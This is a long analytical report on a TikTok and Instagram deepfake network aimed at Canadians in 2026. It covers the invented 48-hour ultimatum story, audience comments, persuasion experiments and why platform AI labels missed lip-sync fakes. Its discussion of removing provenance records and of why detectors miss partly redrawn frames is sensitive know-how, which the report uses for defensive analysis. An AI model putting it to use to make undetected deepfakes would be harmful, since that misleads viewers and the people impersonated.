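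Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to amend the bill to state expressly that safety plans must cover recommender systems and content moderation, among other things, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). If that amendment brought data about recommendations into the plans, researchers could also ask how a feed had spread a particular set of videos. As of 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which ones pass.

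## What the videos claimed about Canada and the United States

Canada was the subject of 84% of the network's videos, or about 2,700 of the 3,201, according to Steel and colleagues. Videos about the trade war received 71% of plays, or about 15.7 million. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of videos posted and the second is a share of plays. Viewers and the platforms' ranking systems determined how often each video played, so the 71% partly reflects what held people's attention during a trade war.

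The network's videos on all other topics drew the remaining 29% of plays, or roughly 6.4 million. This suggests that videos about the autumn's four votes made up a fairly small part of what people watched, though the videos are hard to sort by topic because one script, like that of Raven's reel, can cover several.

### The main themes

The videos often covered tariffs and jobs together, as in Raven's reel. The trade-war category includes economic fallout, so a script about layoffs could fall under it even if it barely mentioned trade.

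The operators also used bad news about housing and the wider economy. In two of the Andrei Jikh reels, the fake Jikh warns of a "real estate correction" and says that Canada's economy is collapsing "even faster than previously thought". The economy was in fact growing slowly. The Logic reported on 30 November that it grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the latest quarter, or about half a percent in three months. Some industries were in trouble, however. The Logic also reported that Ottawa was putting $6.5 billion into the forest industry, which tariffs had hit hard.

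The clearest examples of videos about Alberta separatism are the deepfakes of Cole Bennett, who was posting about the referendum at the time. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words," he told Serapio. Raven's reel came out after the vote, when people were still arguing about the topic. That timing fits an operation that followed the news better than one trying to sway the referendum.

Donald Trump and Mark Carney appear as opponents in the network's biggest story.

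### The 48-hour ultimatum

In one story, Trump gives Canada a 48-hour ultimatum and Carney responds by cancelling $8 billion in American defence contracts. Steel and colleagues write, "This never happened," in a passage quoted in CityNews Toronto's *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026). They found the story in 161 videos on 129 accounts, with 5.1 million plays in total.

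| | Videos | Plays | Plays per video (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum story | 161 (5%) | 5.1 million (23%) | 31,700 |
| All other videos | 3,040 (95%) | 17.0 million (77%) | 5,600 |
| Whole network | 3,201 | 22.1 million | 6,900 |

Videos about the ultimatum averaged between five and six times as many plays as the network's other videos. One very popular video could account for part of this gap, but even if it had 3 million of the plays, the other 160 would have averaged about 13,000, more than twice the average for the rest of the network. The story itself seems to have appealed to viewers, or at least to have led the ranking systems to show the videos more often.

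Leaving out the ultimatum also lowers the trade war's share of plays from 71% to about 62%, assuming the researchers counted it as a trade story, which seems likely.

The story appeared on 129 accounts, 44% of the network, and at least 97 of them posted it exactly once. Only three accounts were active when the count began in August, so the story must have either arrived later or stayed in circulation for weeks. A 48-hour deadline suits a recommendation feed, which doesn't show videos in date order. Someone who saw the video two weeks after its release could easily have thought the deadline hadn't passed.

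### What the two governments did

The real event closest to the invented ultimatum was probably the collapse of trade talks on 22 August. Carney blamed the collapse on an American "power play", Miller reported in *Canada's Carney says US made last-minute ‘power play’ as trade talks collapse* (2026). According to Parks in *Carney outlines last-minute issues with US-Canada trade negotiations* (2026), he said American negotiators wanted to keep some tariffs on cars, limit Canada's right to sign trade deals with other countries and restrict its language protections.

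Trump replied on his social network, Truth Social, accusing Canada of wanting the "benefits of being a State", Sinkewicz (2026) wrote in *Trump fires back at Canada after Carney suspends trade talks*.

Canada did retaliate, but with tariffs. On 25 August, Carney announced "dollar-for-dollar" duties starting on 8 September, as Rowe reported in *WATCH LIVE* (2026).

On 8 September, Trump ordered a $50 billion block on federal contracts for Canadian goods, arguing that Canada had kept American companies from competing for its own contracts (Carter, 2026, *Trump orders $50 billion federal contracting block on Canadian goods*). The invented story reverses the roles, with Canada cutting off American suppliers. Whoever wrote it may have had this order in mind, or may just have wanted a dramatic ending.

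If Canada had really cancelled a defence contract on that scale, American manufacturers would have had to tell their shareholders, and opposition MPs would have questioned the government in Parliament. But viewers had some reason to believe the story, because in March 2025 Canada had begun reviewing its plan to buy 88 American F-35 fighter jets.

A sudden threat from Trump was also believable. In January 2026 he had threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China, Fortune (2026) reported. In late September, news broke that Carney had carefully examined the possibility of Trump ordering an invasion. The defence minister, David McGuinty, responded that analysing such risks was normal, according to CP24's *‘Analyzing risk scenarios’ normal, defence minister says amid Carney’s U.S. invasion comments* (2026). Someone who had heard that news would be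 unlikely to doubt a 48-hour deadline.

### Invented events, distorted ones and opinions

Steel and colleagues found clear falsehoods in the most-watched videos they checked. Choosing videos by play count is a sensible way to find out what people were most likely to have seen, but it cannot show what share of all 3,201 videos were false, because an alarming invention may spread further than a dull opinion. At least 5% of the videos, with 23% of the plays, told the made-up ultimatum story.

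The true share could be far higher. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel et al., 2026) examined 5,894 posts on pages aimed at Canadians in the Facebook network that the Observatory exposed in June, and found that 54% were false or unsupported. That figure can't be used to estimate the proportion on TikTok and Instagram, because it covers a much broader set of posts than the most popular ones and includes claims that merely lacked support.

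The false claims are of several kinds. The ultimatum is a fabrication, since it never happened. In August, AI-generated videos spread another fabrication, that Trump had expelled 58 Canadian diplomats from Washington. Media Bias Fact Check (2026) lists that claim as a "blatant lie", and nothing ties it to this network. Both stories include precise numbers, which make them sound like news reports.

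In January, before the network's first known post, a TikTok video with more than 899,000 views claimed that Canada had "just declared war" on the United States if it attacked Greenland. According to CJME, Carney had said that Canada would honour its NATO obligations, which include treating an attack on one member as an attack on all under Article 5. He didn't mention war, and invoking Article 5 does not automatically declare one. A misleading claim like this, based on a real statement, takes longer to correct than an invented one because the correction must first acknowledge what is true.

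The two governments disagree about some claims. Snopes looked into a rumour that Canada had left the talks because Trump demanded changes to its French-language rules. The rumour came from Carney, whose account Trump's top trade negotiator called a "funny fake story". A video that repeated Carney's version would be one-sided, but the people who posted it would not have made the story up.

Anyone writing scripts from the day's headlines could also pick up falsehoods from politicians without inventing anything. Trump, for example, claimed that Chinese and Russian ships were "constantly surrounding" Canada and that the country essentially had no military. According to a fact check carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station, the ships never surrounded Canada, and Canada's military helps run North American air defence with the United States.

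The fake Jikh's claim that Canada is building a future beyond the United States is an opinion, and plenty of Canadians would agree with it. His housing warning is partly a forecast. A fact-checker can do little with either, but both reels are still deceptive because Jikh never said these things. Checking claims one at a time would catch the ultimatum but miss this deception, which applies to every deepfake in the network, including any whose script is entirely true.

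### Arguing both sides

The accounts took both sides of the trade dispute. Their narrators also switched nationality, "presenting themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others", according to the researchers quoted by CityNews Toronto.

A Canadian who blames Ottawa for the tariffs, or an American who blames Washington, appears to be speaking against their own side, which tends to make a speaker more believable. The operators could give any face whichever nationality suited the script.

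Some of the contradictions are stronger than others. The two Jikh reels clash in tone, but one person could consistently hold both views. A narrator who is Canadian in one video and American in the next is harder to explain. Dual citizenship would be an odd explanation for a pattern across a network of fake accounts.

The network took both sides, but a false story that makes Canadians angry at Washington does not offset one that makes them angry at Ottawa, and the two may well reach different people. A feed that follows viewing habits is likely to show people more of whichever videos they linger on, defiant or gloomy, so the operators would not need to know which viewers preferred which kind.

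Other networks aimed at the same disputes, such as the accounts on X that Graphika described and the YouTube channels exposed in April, took clearer positions that anyone could recognise after seeing several posts. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the YouTube channels based their case for secession on grievances that Albertans really held.

### What the scripts suggest about their makers

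Steel and colleagues conclude that the operators were willing to spread falsehoods that set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. The scripts give only mixed support for the stronger claim that division was the operators' goal.

At least one earlier influence operation argued both sides on purpose. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, used a Facebook page posing as a group of proud Texans to promote an anti-Islam protest in Houston, and another posing as a group of American Muslims to promote a counter-protest at the same place and time. Each page kept a consistent identity, because the deception depended on followers believing in it. The operators of the TikTok and Instagram network did not keep their narrators' identities consistent.

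The ultimatum also does not fit well with a campaign to divide Canadians, because it gives them a common opponent. Many would have cheered Carney's supposed response. Some who already disliked him might have thought it reckless, so the story could still have started arguments, but it is not an obvious choice for that purpose. It fits better with a campaign to turn Canadians against the United States. However, the researchers found that the accounts did not push any foreign government's narratives.

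A second possibility is that the operators just wanted attention. If so, they would choose subjects already in the news, exaggerate them, repeat whatever worked and not care which side they supported. Much of the content looks like this. The Facebook network's content did too. Its pages often paired real topics with fictional quotes or statistics and earned money from advertising.

Political content can come from people with no political aim. In April, TikTok reviewed 304 accounts after reports of fake pro-Trump avatars. It said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were seeking engagement, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). TikTok had internal records that outsiders lack, but it also had an interest in finding spam rather than a covert campaign on its platform. If it was right, even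 a consistent political line is poor evidence of a political motive.

The 84% figure is a problem for this explanation. Operators who wanted only plays could have targeted the United States, which has more than eight times as many people as Canada, or made videos about recipes or celebrity gossip, which would have carried less risk than politics. Perhaps they tried Canadian politics, found that it did well and stayed with it, but the concentration on one mid-sized country still needs explaining.

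The contradictions could also be a by-product of automation. A program might collect headlines, use a language model to write a script about each, and pair each script with a stolen clip. Unless the prompt specifies who the narrator is, the model may write as a Canadian one day and an American the next. It might even invent an ultimatum. But the same invention would not normally appear in 161 videos, so a person or an automatic rule must have caused it to be reused. Even if the scripts were automated, somebody chose to aim them at Canada.

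Based on the scripts alone, the best explanation is that the videos were produced automatically to attract attention, mainly because the characters switch nationality so carelessly. The case is not strong, because people who wanted to sow division might also accept sloppy characters if it let them make a hundred videos a day, particularly if they expected most viewers to see only one.

The posting times of the 161 ultimatum videos would help show why the operators posted so many. If a few came first and the rest followed once those had become popular, the operators were probably trying to get more plays. If dozens of accounts posted the story within hours of each other, before anyone could know how popular it would be, the operators had more likely planned to promote it.

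## Who watched, and what their comments show

Most of the network's TikTok followers are registered in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467), according to Steel and colleagues. The United States has more than eight times as many people, so someone in Canada was about nine times as likely to follow one of the accounts. This is fairly good evidence that the network appealed to Canadians in particular. However, the total for the 257 accounts probably counts some people more than once, and followers, like plays, can be bought.

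Followers account for very little of the audience, however, and most of the plays probably came from the For You feed. The accounts probably gained their followers through that reach, as a few of the people who came across a video in the feed tapped "follow".

### From plays to people

The followers' locations don't show where the plays came from, because a video that starts in someone's feed counts as a play even if that person doesn't follow the account. A Canadian worried about tariffs might follow an account that an American scrolls past, and both would add a play. The follower figures also leave out Instagram and its 4 million plays.

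Outsiders can't tell how many Canadians were behind TikTok's 18 million plays, because they don't know how many of the plays happened in Canada or how many of the videos each viewer saw. If 80% of the plays were Canadian and the average viewer saw five videos, the network reached about 2.9 million people in Canada, but if 40% were Canadian and the average viewer saw 50, it reached about 145,000. The second case is plausible because the feed tends to show people more of whatever they linger on.

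Play counts also leave out people who heard a claim second-hand. In 2025, a deepfake of Mark Carney announcing controversial car regulations spread from TikTok to X and drew millions of views. DFRLab found that TikTok influencers kept repeating its claims to their followers, even though the video carried an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually removed.

### What the commenters noticed

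Only 6.3% of commenters said that a video was inauthentic or propaganda, CityNews Toronto reported, citing *Stolen Faces*. The rest agreed or argued with the video's claims. About one in ten wrote to the narrator as if someone real would read the comment, offering thanks or compliments, or saying that the narrator should check the facts.

A viewer who tells a deepfake to check its facts has rejected its claim but still believes the person shown is really speaking. That viewer may understand tariffs correctly and still think Andrei Jikh or Ashley Hetherington said what is in the video. Arguing in the comments therefore shows that the script did not persuade a viewer, but it is poor evidence that they recognized the video as fake.

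The 6.3% probably overstates the share of commenters who recognised a deepfake, because it includes those who called a video "propaganda". A real person can read out propaganda, and people often use the word for anything they disagree with.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) runs into the same problem as *Stolen Faces*. It examines reactions to a March 2024 X post in which the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording that supposedly caught Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. In the 106 most-liked comments, people generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it clashed with their politics. Some believed the recording and rejected only Gould's story about it.

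Choosing the most-liked comments also affects the findings, because these comments show what other users wanted to endorse. A random sample would include more of the short, unnoticed replies that make up much of a comment section.

### Why silence is not belief

Most people who watch a video never comment on it, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Someone who takes the narrator for a fellow Canadian has more reason to reply than someone who thinks the video is fake. Viewers who think it is fake can swipe to the next one, since arguing with a machine seems pointless and some users know that a comment may help the video spread.

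Comments can greatly understate how many viewers recognised a fake if those viewers comment less often than the others. Suppose that 100,000 people watch a video and 40,000 of them realise it is fake. If one in 1,000 of those people comments to say so, and one in 100 of the others comments on the content, there will be 40 comments calling it fake and 600 that don't. Only 6.3% of the comments would then call the video fake, even though 40% of viewers realised it was.

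The comments could also overstate how many viewers recognised the fake, because some people enjoy exposing fakes and feel a duty to warn others. If viewers who recognised it were three times as likely to comment as everyone else, a figure of 6.3% would mean that only about 2% of viewers had recognised it.

Some people who notice a fake report it elsewhere instead of commenting on the video. Cole Bennett told Serapio that he learned of his deepfakes because followers sent him the videos, though those fakes may not have come from this network. Account owners can also delete comments or filter out those containing chosen words, such as "fake" and "AI". There is no evidence that the operators did this, but it would have been easy. They could also have written some of the friendly comments themselves.

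The comments show that at least some people believed the narrators were real, but not what share of the audience did. They also gave other viewers little warning, since only about one in 20 questioned the video.

### How well people recognise deepfakes

Experiments can question everyone who watches a video, including people who would never comment. Their results suggest that who chooses to comment does not fully explain the low share of sceptical comments. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants who saw one deepfake among four genuine videos were no more likely to notice anything unusual than those who saw only genuine ones. In another group, who knew that at least one video was fake, only 21.6% identified the deepfake alone, and nearly half marked more than one video as fake.

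The first result is more relevant here because people scrolling through TikTok usually haven't been told to look for a fake. The second is a reason not to simply tell the public to be more suspicious, since people who expect deepfakes start to mistake genuine footage for them.

People are probably worse at spotting deepfakes on a phone than in most tests. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake on a small screen, or when they agreed with what it said. Both conditions apply to someone watching a recommendation feed on a phone if the feed selects videos expressing opinions that keep them watching.

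### Whether such videos change minds

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether people rely on a deepfake when they judge the person in it. One used a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who appeared to confess to her followers that she had eaten meat. They made the deepfake with software trained on one three-minute video of an actor telling an unrelated story. They showed 223 people in Britain either the deepfake or a real recording of the actor reading the same script, with or without a warning that the video was a deepfake.

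Without a warning, participants found the deepfake about as convincing as the genuine recording. Because of the video, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake believed that Palmer had been seen eating a burger, compared with 83.3% of those who saw the genuine recording. The warning reduced the figure for the deepfake to 56%. Of the 30 warned participants who accepted that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she was guilty.

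Every group in that experiment was shown the confession, but an earlier experiment, with 275 people in the United States, had a control group that was not. In the earlier test, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

| What participants saw | Believed the official guilty because of the video |
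|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was fake | 47.1% |

Each of these rows covers only 34 to 48 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the first two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say why people who knew a video was fake still relied on it. They may have been unable to put it out of their minds. But the official and the influencer were invented, and participants had almost nothing else to go on, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations.

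A confession is also an unusual kind of message, because only the speaker's word supports it. The network's narrators mostly talked about other people and events. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a deepfake closer to theirs, in which a woman on a podcast says she saw a local politician flee a hit-and-run crash. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read a briefing on the crash that did not accuse him. Those who also saw the video thought him guiltier than those who read only the briefing, and a warning reduced this effect without removing it. Differences between the groups accounted for about a third of the variation in how guilty people thought he was, which is a lot for an experiment of this sort.

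In the second experiment, some participants heard that the woman was a respected doctor and others heard that she had convictions for fraud. The deepfake still had about half as much effect on participants who were warned and told of the convictions as it had on unwarned participants who thought she was a doctor. This suggests that viewers may not discount a stranger with a machine-made username. The network's faces may even have had an advantage, since they belonged to people who talk to cameras for a living.

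Both sets of experiments probably overstate how much one of the network's videos could change opinions about the trade war. The participants had never heard of the official, the influencer or the politician, so most of what they knew about them came from a minute or two of video. Canadians, by contrast, had been hearing about Trump and tariffs for almost two years. The paid participants also watched attentively and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas a TikTok user may watch a video for three seconds and forget it within hours.

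However, the experiments showed each person one video, once. Repetition tends to make a claim seem truer, and the ultimatum story appeared in 161 videos. It is also easier to convince people that a new, specific event happened than to give them a new opinion. A video could plausibly convince someone that Carney had cancelled $8 billion in contracts without changing what they thought of him.

### Deepfakes in the 2025 election

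Deepfakes did not attract much attention during Canada's 2025 federal election. Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts containing images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, including election day on the 28th. They ran the images through a detector and used language models to judge the purpose of each suspected fake and the politics of whoever posted it.

The detector flagged 5.86% of the images overall, with rates of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. In a test on 1,220 images that people had checked by hand, the detector passed 99.2% of the real ones and caught 77.9% of the fakes. Correcting for both kinds of error, with the same formula as for the network's synthetic voices, raises the estimated overall share of fakes to about 6.6%.

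About half of the suspected fakes were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, deepfakes received 0.52% of views, and those that Livernoche and colleagues classed as politically harmful received 0.12%. Given how common deepfakes were on X, the average post with one got roughly one-sixteenth as many views as the average post with a genuine image. The main exception was realistic, news-like fabrications, which were rarer but drew more views than most other political fakes.

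These results are reassuring about X in April 2025, but they are weak evidence about TikTok in the autumn of 2026. The researchers looked only at still images, and a detector for wholly synthetic pictures might well miss real footage with a redrawn mouth. They also left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. The network's TikTok accounts averaged about 120 followers in Canada and the United States combined, so that rule would probably have excluded many of them. Most accounts that posted many deepfakes in 2025 had small followings, which limited their reach on X far more than it would on TikTok, which recommends videos from strangers.

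The network's videos, in which a familiar-looking person calmly describes a made-up ultimatum, are closer to realistic fabricated news than to the more common cartoonish attacks on politicians.

The 2025 study compares deepfakes with everything else in its sample, an advantage over the raw count of 22.1 million plays. If ten million Canadians each saw 100 TikTok videos a day, the network's average of about 200,000 daily TikTok plays would make up one in every 5,000 videos seen, even if all of those plays were in Canada. The network's share of views of trade-war videos would be much higher and more useful to know, but only TikTok could work it out.

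### Exposure is not influence

Steel and colleagues measured how often the videos played and how some viewers reacted, but not changes in anyone's opinions or votes. The results of the autumn's four votes cannot show the videos' effect either, because nobody knows how people would have voted without them.

Researchers could still learn something by asking people whether they remember the 48-hour ultimatum. Since it never happened, anyone who remembers it as real must have heard about it from the network, someone repeating the story or another false source, or be misremembering. Some respondents will claim to remember almost anything, so researchers should also ask about an invented event that nobody has circulated. If 12% remembered the ultimatum and 8% remembered the invented event, about 4% of respondents probably remembered the ultimatum because they had encountered the story. To find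 out whether it had also changed their view of Carney or Trump, researchers would need to have asked the same people for their views before August.

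## Why TikTok's AI labels missed most of the videos

Steel and colleagues found that TikTok labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated. According to Mon Carnet's summary of *Stolen Faces*, TikTok labelled 92% of the videos featuring the network's fully generated avatars, which use no real person's footage.

The operators never disclosed their use of AI, so the labels must have come from TikTok. TikTok could have relied on data attached to the files, on detection software or on human moderators. Both kinds of video came from the same network over the same three months, so the gap probably has to do with how the operators made them.

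These rates apply only to the time of the check, because labels can appear later. In July 2025, NPR identified two TikTok accounts that used AI to copy real creators' videos. Labels appeared on the accounts' videos only after the story ran, according to Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025). Either TikTok or the account owners could have added them, apparently in response to the reporting.

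### What the platforms require

TikTok's rules have covered lip-sync deepfakes since at least March 2023, when *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) listed video of a real person speaking with their words changed as an example of synthetic media. Users had to disclose realistic fakes and could not post any that showed a private individual. The rules that took effect in May 2024 allowed a private adult's likeness with that person's permission. Users could post labelled AI videos of public figures, but not ones that falsely showed them endorsing something or being bullied.

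TikTok (2024) defined public figures as adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities. Andrei Jikh might count as a celebrity, but a creator with a few thousand followers probably would not. A deepfake of the smaller creator would then have broken that version of the rules even with a label.

TikTok requires clear labels on realistic AI depictions of people or scenes and bans AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals", according to a summary of its rules from September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The summary, *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, does not distinguish between private and public figures. The videos about the invented 48-hour ultimatum clearly mislead about a matter of public importance, so they broke the rules with or without a label.

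Instagram tightened its rules on 2 December 2026, four weeks after the researchers stopped collecting data. It already required labels on video and audio made or altered with AI, so Raven's reel broke the earlier rule too. BDM's *Instagram durcit ses règles sur l'utilisation de l'IA* (2026) reports that the new rule extends to any AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for a real photo, video or recording. Instagram will no longer recommend such content without a label, and may stop recommending everything from accounts that repeatedly post it unlabeled. Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Meta announced the same approach for Facebook.

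*Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that minor AI edits and obviously stylised material, such as cartoons, are exempt. A lip-sync deepfake changes only a small part of the picture but everything the person says, so it would be odd to treat it as a minor edit.

In August, Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts were not clearly labelled, but it left other kinds of low-quality AI content alone (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). This earlier measure probably did not reach the network's stolen faces, because they belonged to real people such as Ashley Hetherington.

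All these rules depend first on the poster, who ticks a box or adds a caption so that the platform shows a label. This works for people with no reason to hide their use of AI, and Instagram tries to avoid giving them one by promising that a label will not reduce a post's visibility. It fails when the video is meant to deceive. The new penalty for leaving out a label applies only if Instagram detects the AI some other way, and the 4% figure shows how rarely TikTok managed that with this kind of fake. Instagram's detection rate for the network is unknown.

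### Provenance data and watermarks

A platform can also learn that a video is AI-made from a record attached to the file. The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera or program that supports C2PA saves a video, it attaches a record of what made the file and how it was edited. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The platform checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the hash. If the signature is valid, the hash matches and the record names an AI generator, the platform can label the video without analysing the picture.

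With this method, a missing record doesn't prove that a video was made without AI. Many programs never write one, and anyone can remove one by recording the screen or saving the video in software that doesn't support the standard. When TikTok began reading these records in 2024, it cautioned that automatic labelling might grow slowly because the system could identify only files that carried them (TikTok, 2024). Instagram also looks for IPTC data, a simpler kind of file description, and admits that the signals it relies on are sometimes missing.

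Any step in making the videos, from copying the clip to adding the soundtrack, could have produced a file with no record of its history, whether or not the network's operators intended it. The original clip would not have had a record of AI generation, because it was real.

Invisible watermarks are harder to remove than attached records. They are patterns of tiny changes across the picture that software can read but viewers can't see, and they can survive copying and compression that would strip out a record. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced watermarks for videos made with TikTok's own AI tools and for uploads with C2PA records. A video made with other software and uploaded without a record gets no watermark. Only TikTok can read its watermarks, so they would not help Instagram recognise a fake that began on TikTok.

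Provenance data could explain much of the gap between 4% and 92%. If the operators made their avatars with a commercial service that attaches C2PA records, TikTok could have labelled nearly all of them from those records, without recognising that the faces were artificial. The lip-sync program may not have attached any records. In that case, the 92% would be little evidence of how well TikTok detects fakes.

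Researchers could test this by making a batch of avatars and a batch of lip-sync deepfakes, uploading some of each with their provenance records intact and some without, and counting the labels. They would need to use software that adds no watermark, since a watermark could remain after the record was removed. If the avatars lost their labels when the records were removed, the records would explain the labelling. If TikTok still labelled them, its detection software must be able to recognise a fully generated person.

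In December, Instagram also began certifying genuine footage with a "Capture Camera" label on posts filmed or photographed with its in-app camera. This doesn't require detecting fakes, but most real videos will lack the label for a long time, so viewers can't treat its absence as a warning. Someone could presumably also get the label by using the in-app camera to film a deepfake playing on a screen.

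### Why a mostly genuine picture is hard to classify

When a file has no useful record or watermark, the platform has to judge the video by its content. Detection software analyzes the picture, the sound or both and scores how likely the video is to be fake. The platform labels videos that score above a threshold it chooses.

Lip-sync deepfakes probably score low on detection software because most of each frame is real. A typical phone video is 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, or about 2.1 million pixels per frame. If the redrawn area is 300 by 200 pixels, it makes up about 3% of the frame. Suppose a simple detector divides the frame into small patches, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and averages them. If artificial patches score 0.9 and real ones 0.05, a fully generated frame scores 0.9, while a lip-sync deepfake scores about 0.08, close to the 0.05 of a real frame.

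Shrinking the picture makes this worse. Image classifiers often work on frames about 224 pixels wide to save computing time. At that size, a two-pixel jitter in the original mouth movement becomes less than half a pixel. A detector that checks only one frame a second would also miss most of the remaining evidence, which is in how the mouth moves from one frame to the next.

This is the most likely reason for TikTok's misses if its software was analysing the pictures. The two labelling rates are consistent with it, but they fit the provenance explanation just as well.

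Researchers have partly solved this by cropping the video to the mouth and analysing that area closely over many frames. But Zong and colleagues found that such detectors do worse on fakes from unfamiliar programs, and Chen and Xu found that they do worse on compressed copies. Platforms constantly have to deal with both kinds of video.

Small AI edits are common in real videos too. *Misleading and false content*, part of TikTok's advertising rules, treats lighting changes, background removal and noise reduction as too minor to need disclosure. A detector sensitive enough to detect a redrawn mouth may also flag a beauty filter.

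Although the picture was mostly genuine, nearly all of the network's voices were apparently entirely synthetic. TikTok presumably could have detected them, since the researchers could. But a synthetic voice is weak evidence that anyone has altered the person on screen, because plenty of ordinary TikTok videos have a computer-generated narrator over real footage.

A synthetic voice that matches a visible speaker's lips is much stronger evidence of a deepfake than a synthetic voice alone, because footage of someone saying something else would be out of sync. However, miming to other people's audio is one of TikTok's oldest genres, and those videos can match too. The platform could rule out many of them by checking whether the soundtrack is a popular clip that thousands of people have used. That check would not rule out the network's videos as easily, although the operators did reuse some of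 their stories.

TikTok could also compare new uploads with old ones. Platforms already use video fingerprints, compact summaries of how a clip looks, to find copyrighted material. If a new video matches the hair and eyes in an older one but has a different voice, someone has probably reused the footage. Instagram would not have caught Raven's reel this way when it appeared, unless it also had a copy of Hetherington's TikTok. It could have caught the repeated use of one Andrei Jikh clip, since all six reels were on Instagram. Cropping or mirroring the picture can defeat some fingerprints, but the operators seem not to have needed to do this. Phelippeaux (2026) reported in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d'IA générative* that in November TikTok announced a tool to help creators protect their image and another to detect AI-generated videos.

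The 4% may not reflect any ability to recognise these fakes. If TikTok also labels 4% of genuine videos of people talking to a camera as AI, its system did no better than chance. Researchers could check this by counting the AI labels on the same creators' original posts.

### False alarms at a platform's scale

TikTok could catch more deepfakes by lowering its threshold, but it would also label more real people as fake. How much this matters depends on how common the deepfakes are. If p is the share of videos that are deepfakes, c the share of deepfakes the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

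share of labels that are correct = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload 10 million videos a day of someone talking to a camera, and that one in 1,000 is an undisclosed lip-sync deepfake. That makes 10,000 deepfakes a day, nearly a hundred times the network's final output. A detector that catches 90% of them would find 9,000 a day.

| False-alarm rate | Real videos wrongly labelled per day | Share of labels that are correct |
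|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2,097,900 | 0.4% |
| 3.5% | 349,650 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 90% |

The first three rows use rates from Chen and Xu's tests on unfamiliar videos, on the same videos after adjustment, and at the detector's original setting, in that order. Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, eleven out of twelve labels would be wrong. The last two rows assume the detector catches 90% of the deepfakes, but one strict enough to raise so few false alarms would probably catch far fewer.

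Fully generated videos are easier to label accurately because there are so many of them. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study by Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. The study examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk. If 59% of videos were fakes, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of real videos would be right about more than 99% of the videos it flagged. Kapwing counted what TikTok showed to new accounts, not what people uploaded, so the share of uploads could be much lower. But TikTok can clearly label fully generated videos more freely than lip-sync deepfakes, even if its software detects both equally well. That may explain another part of the gap.

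A detector can be accurate enough for research but not for labeling posts. The one that Livernoche and colleagues used on images from the 2025 election rarely flagged real ones, but its error rates imply that about one in eight flagged images was real. They could correct their total for these errors, but that correction can't identify which flagged images are real, so a platform using the detector would mislabel some creators' real images.

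A false AI label on Instagram would be embarrassing, and the post would also lose recommendations. The creator can ask for a review or add an AI label to restore them. Adding the label is probably quicker, so some people may label real footage as AI-generated to get their audience back.

Platforms can have moderators check the videos a detector flags instead of labeling them all. In the 1% row, the detector flags about 109,000 videos a day. At one minute per video, checking them would take about 230 people working eight-hour days, which is a lot but possible for a company of TikTok's size. A minute may not be enough to find the original clip, and people are poor at spotting deepfakes by eye. But moderators could start with videos that were spreading quickly, since a few popular videos drew much of the network's audience.

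### Looking for accounts instead of videos

In July 2026, TikTok said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) also reported that the company had joined C2PA's steering committee. The network's 257 TikTok accounts were few compared with the 86 million fake accounts that TikTok removed in the first three months of the year (Tubefilter, 2026).

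Judging whole accounts has a statistical advantage because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a detector catches 60% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos, and TikTok investigates an account only when the detector flags at least three of its 11 videos. If the errors are independent, TikTok would investigate 99.4% of accounts that post only deepfakes and about one in 6,400 genuine accounts.

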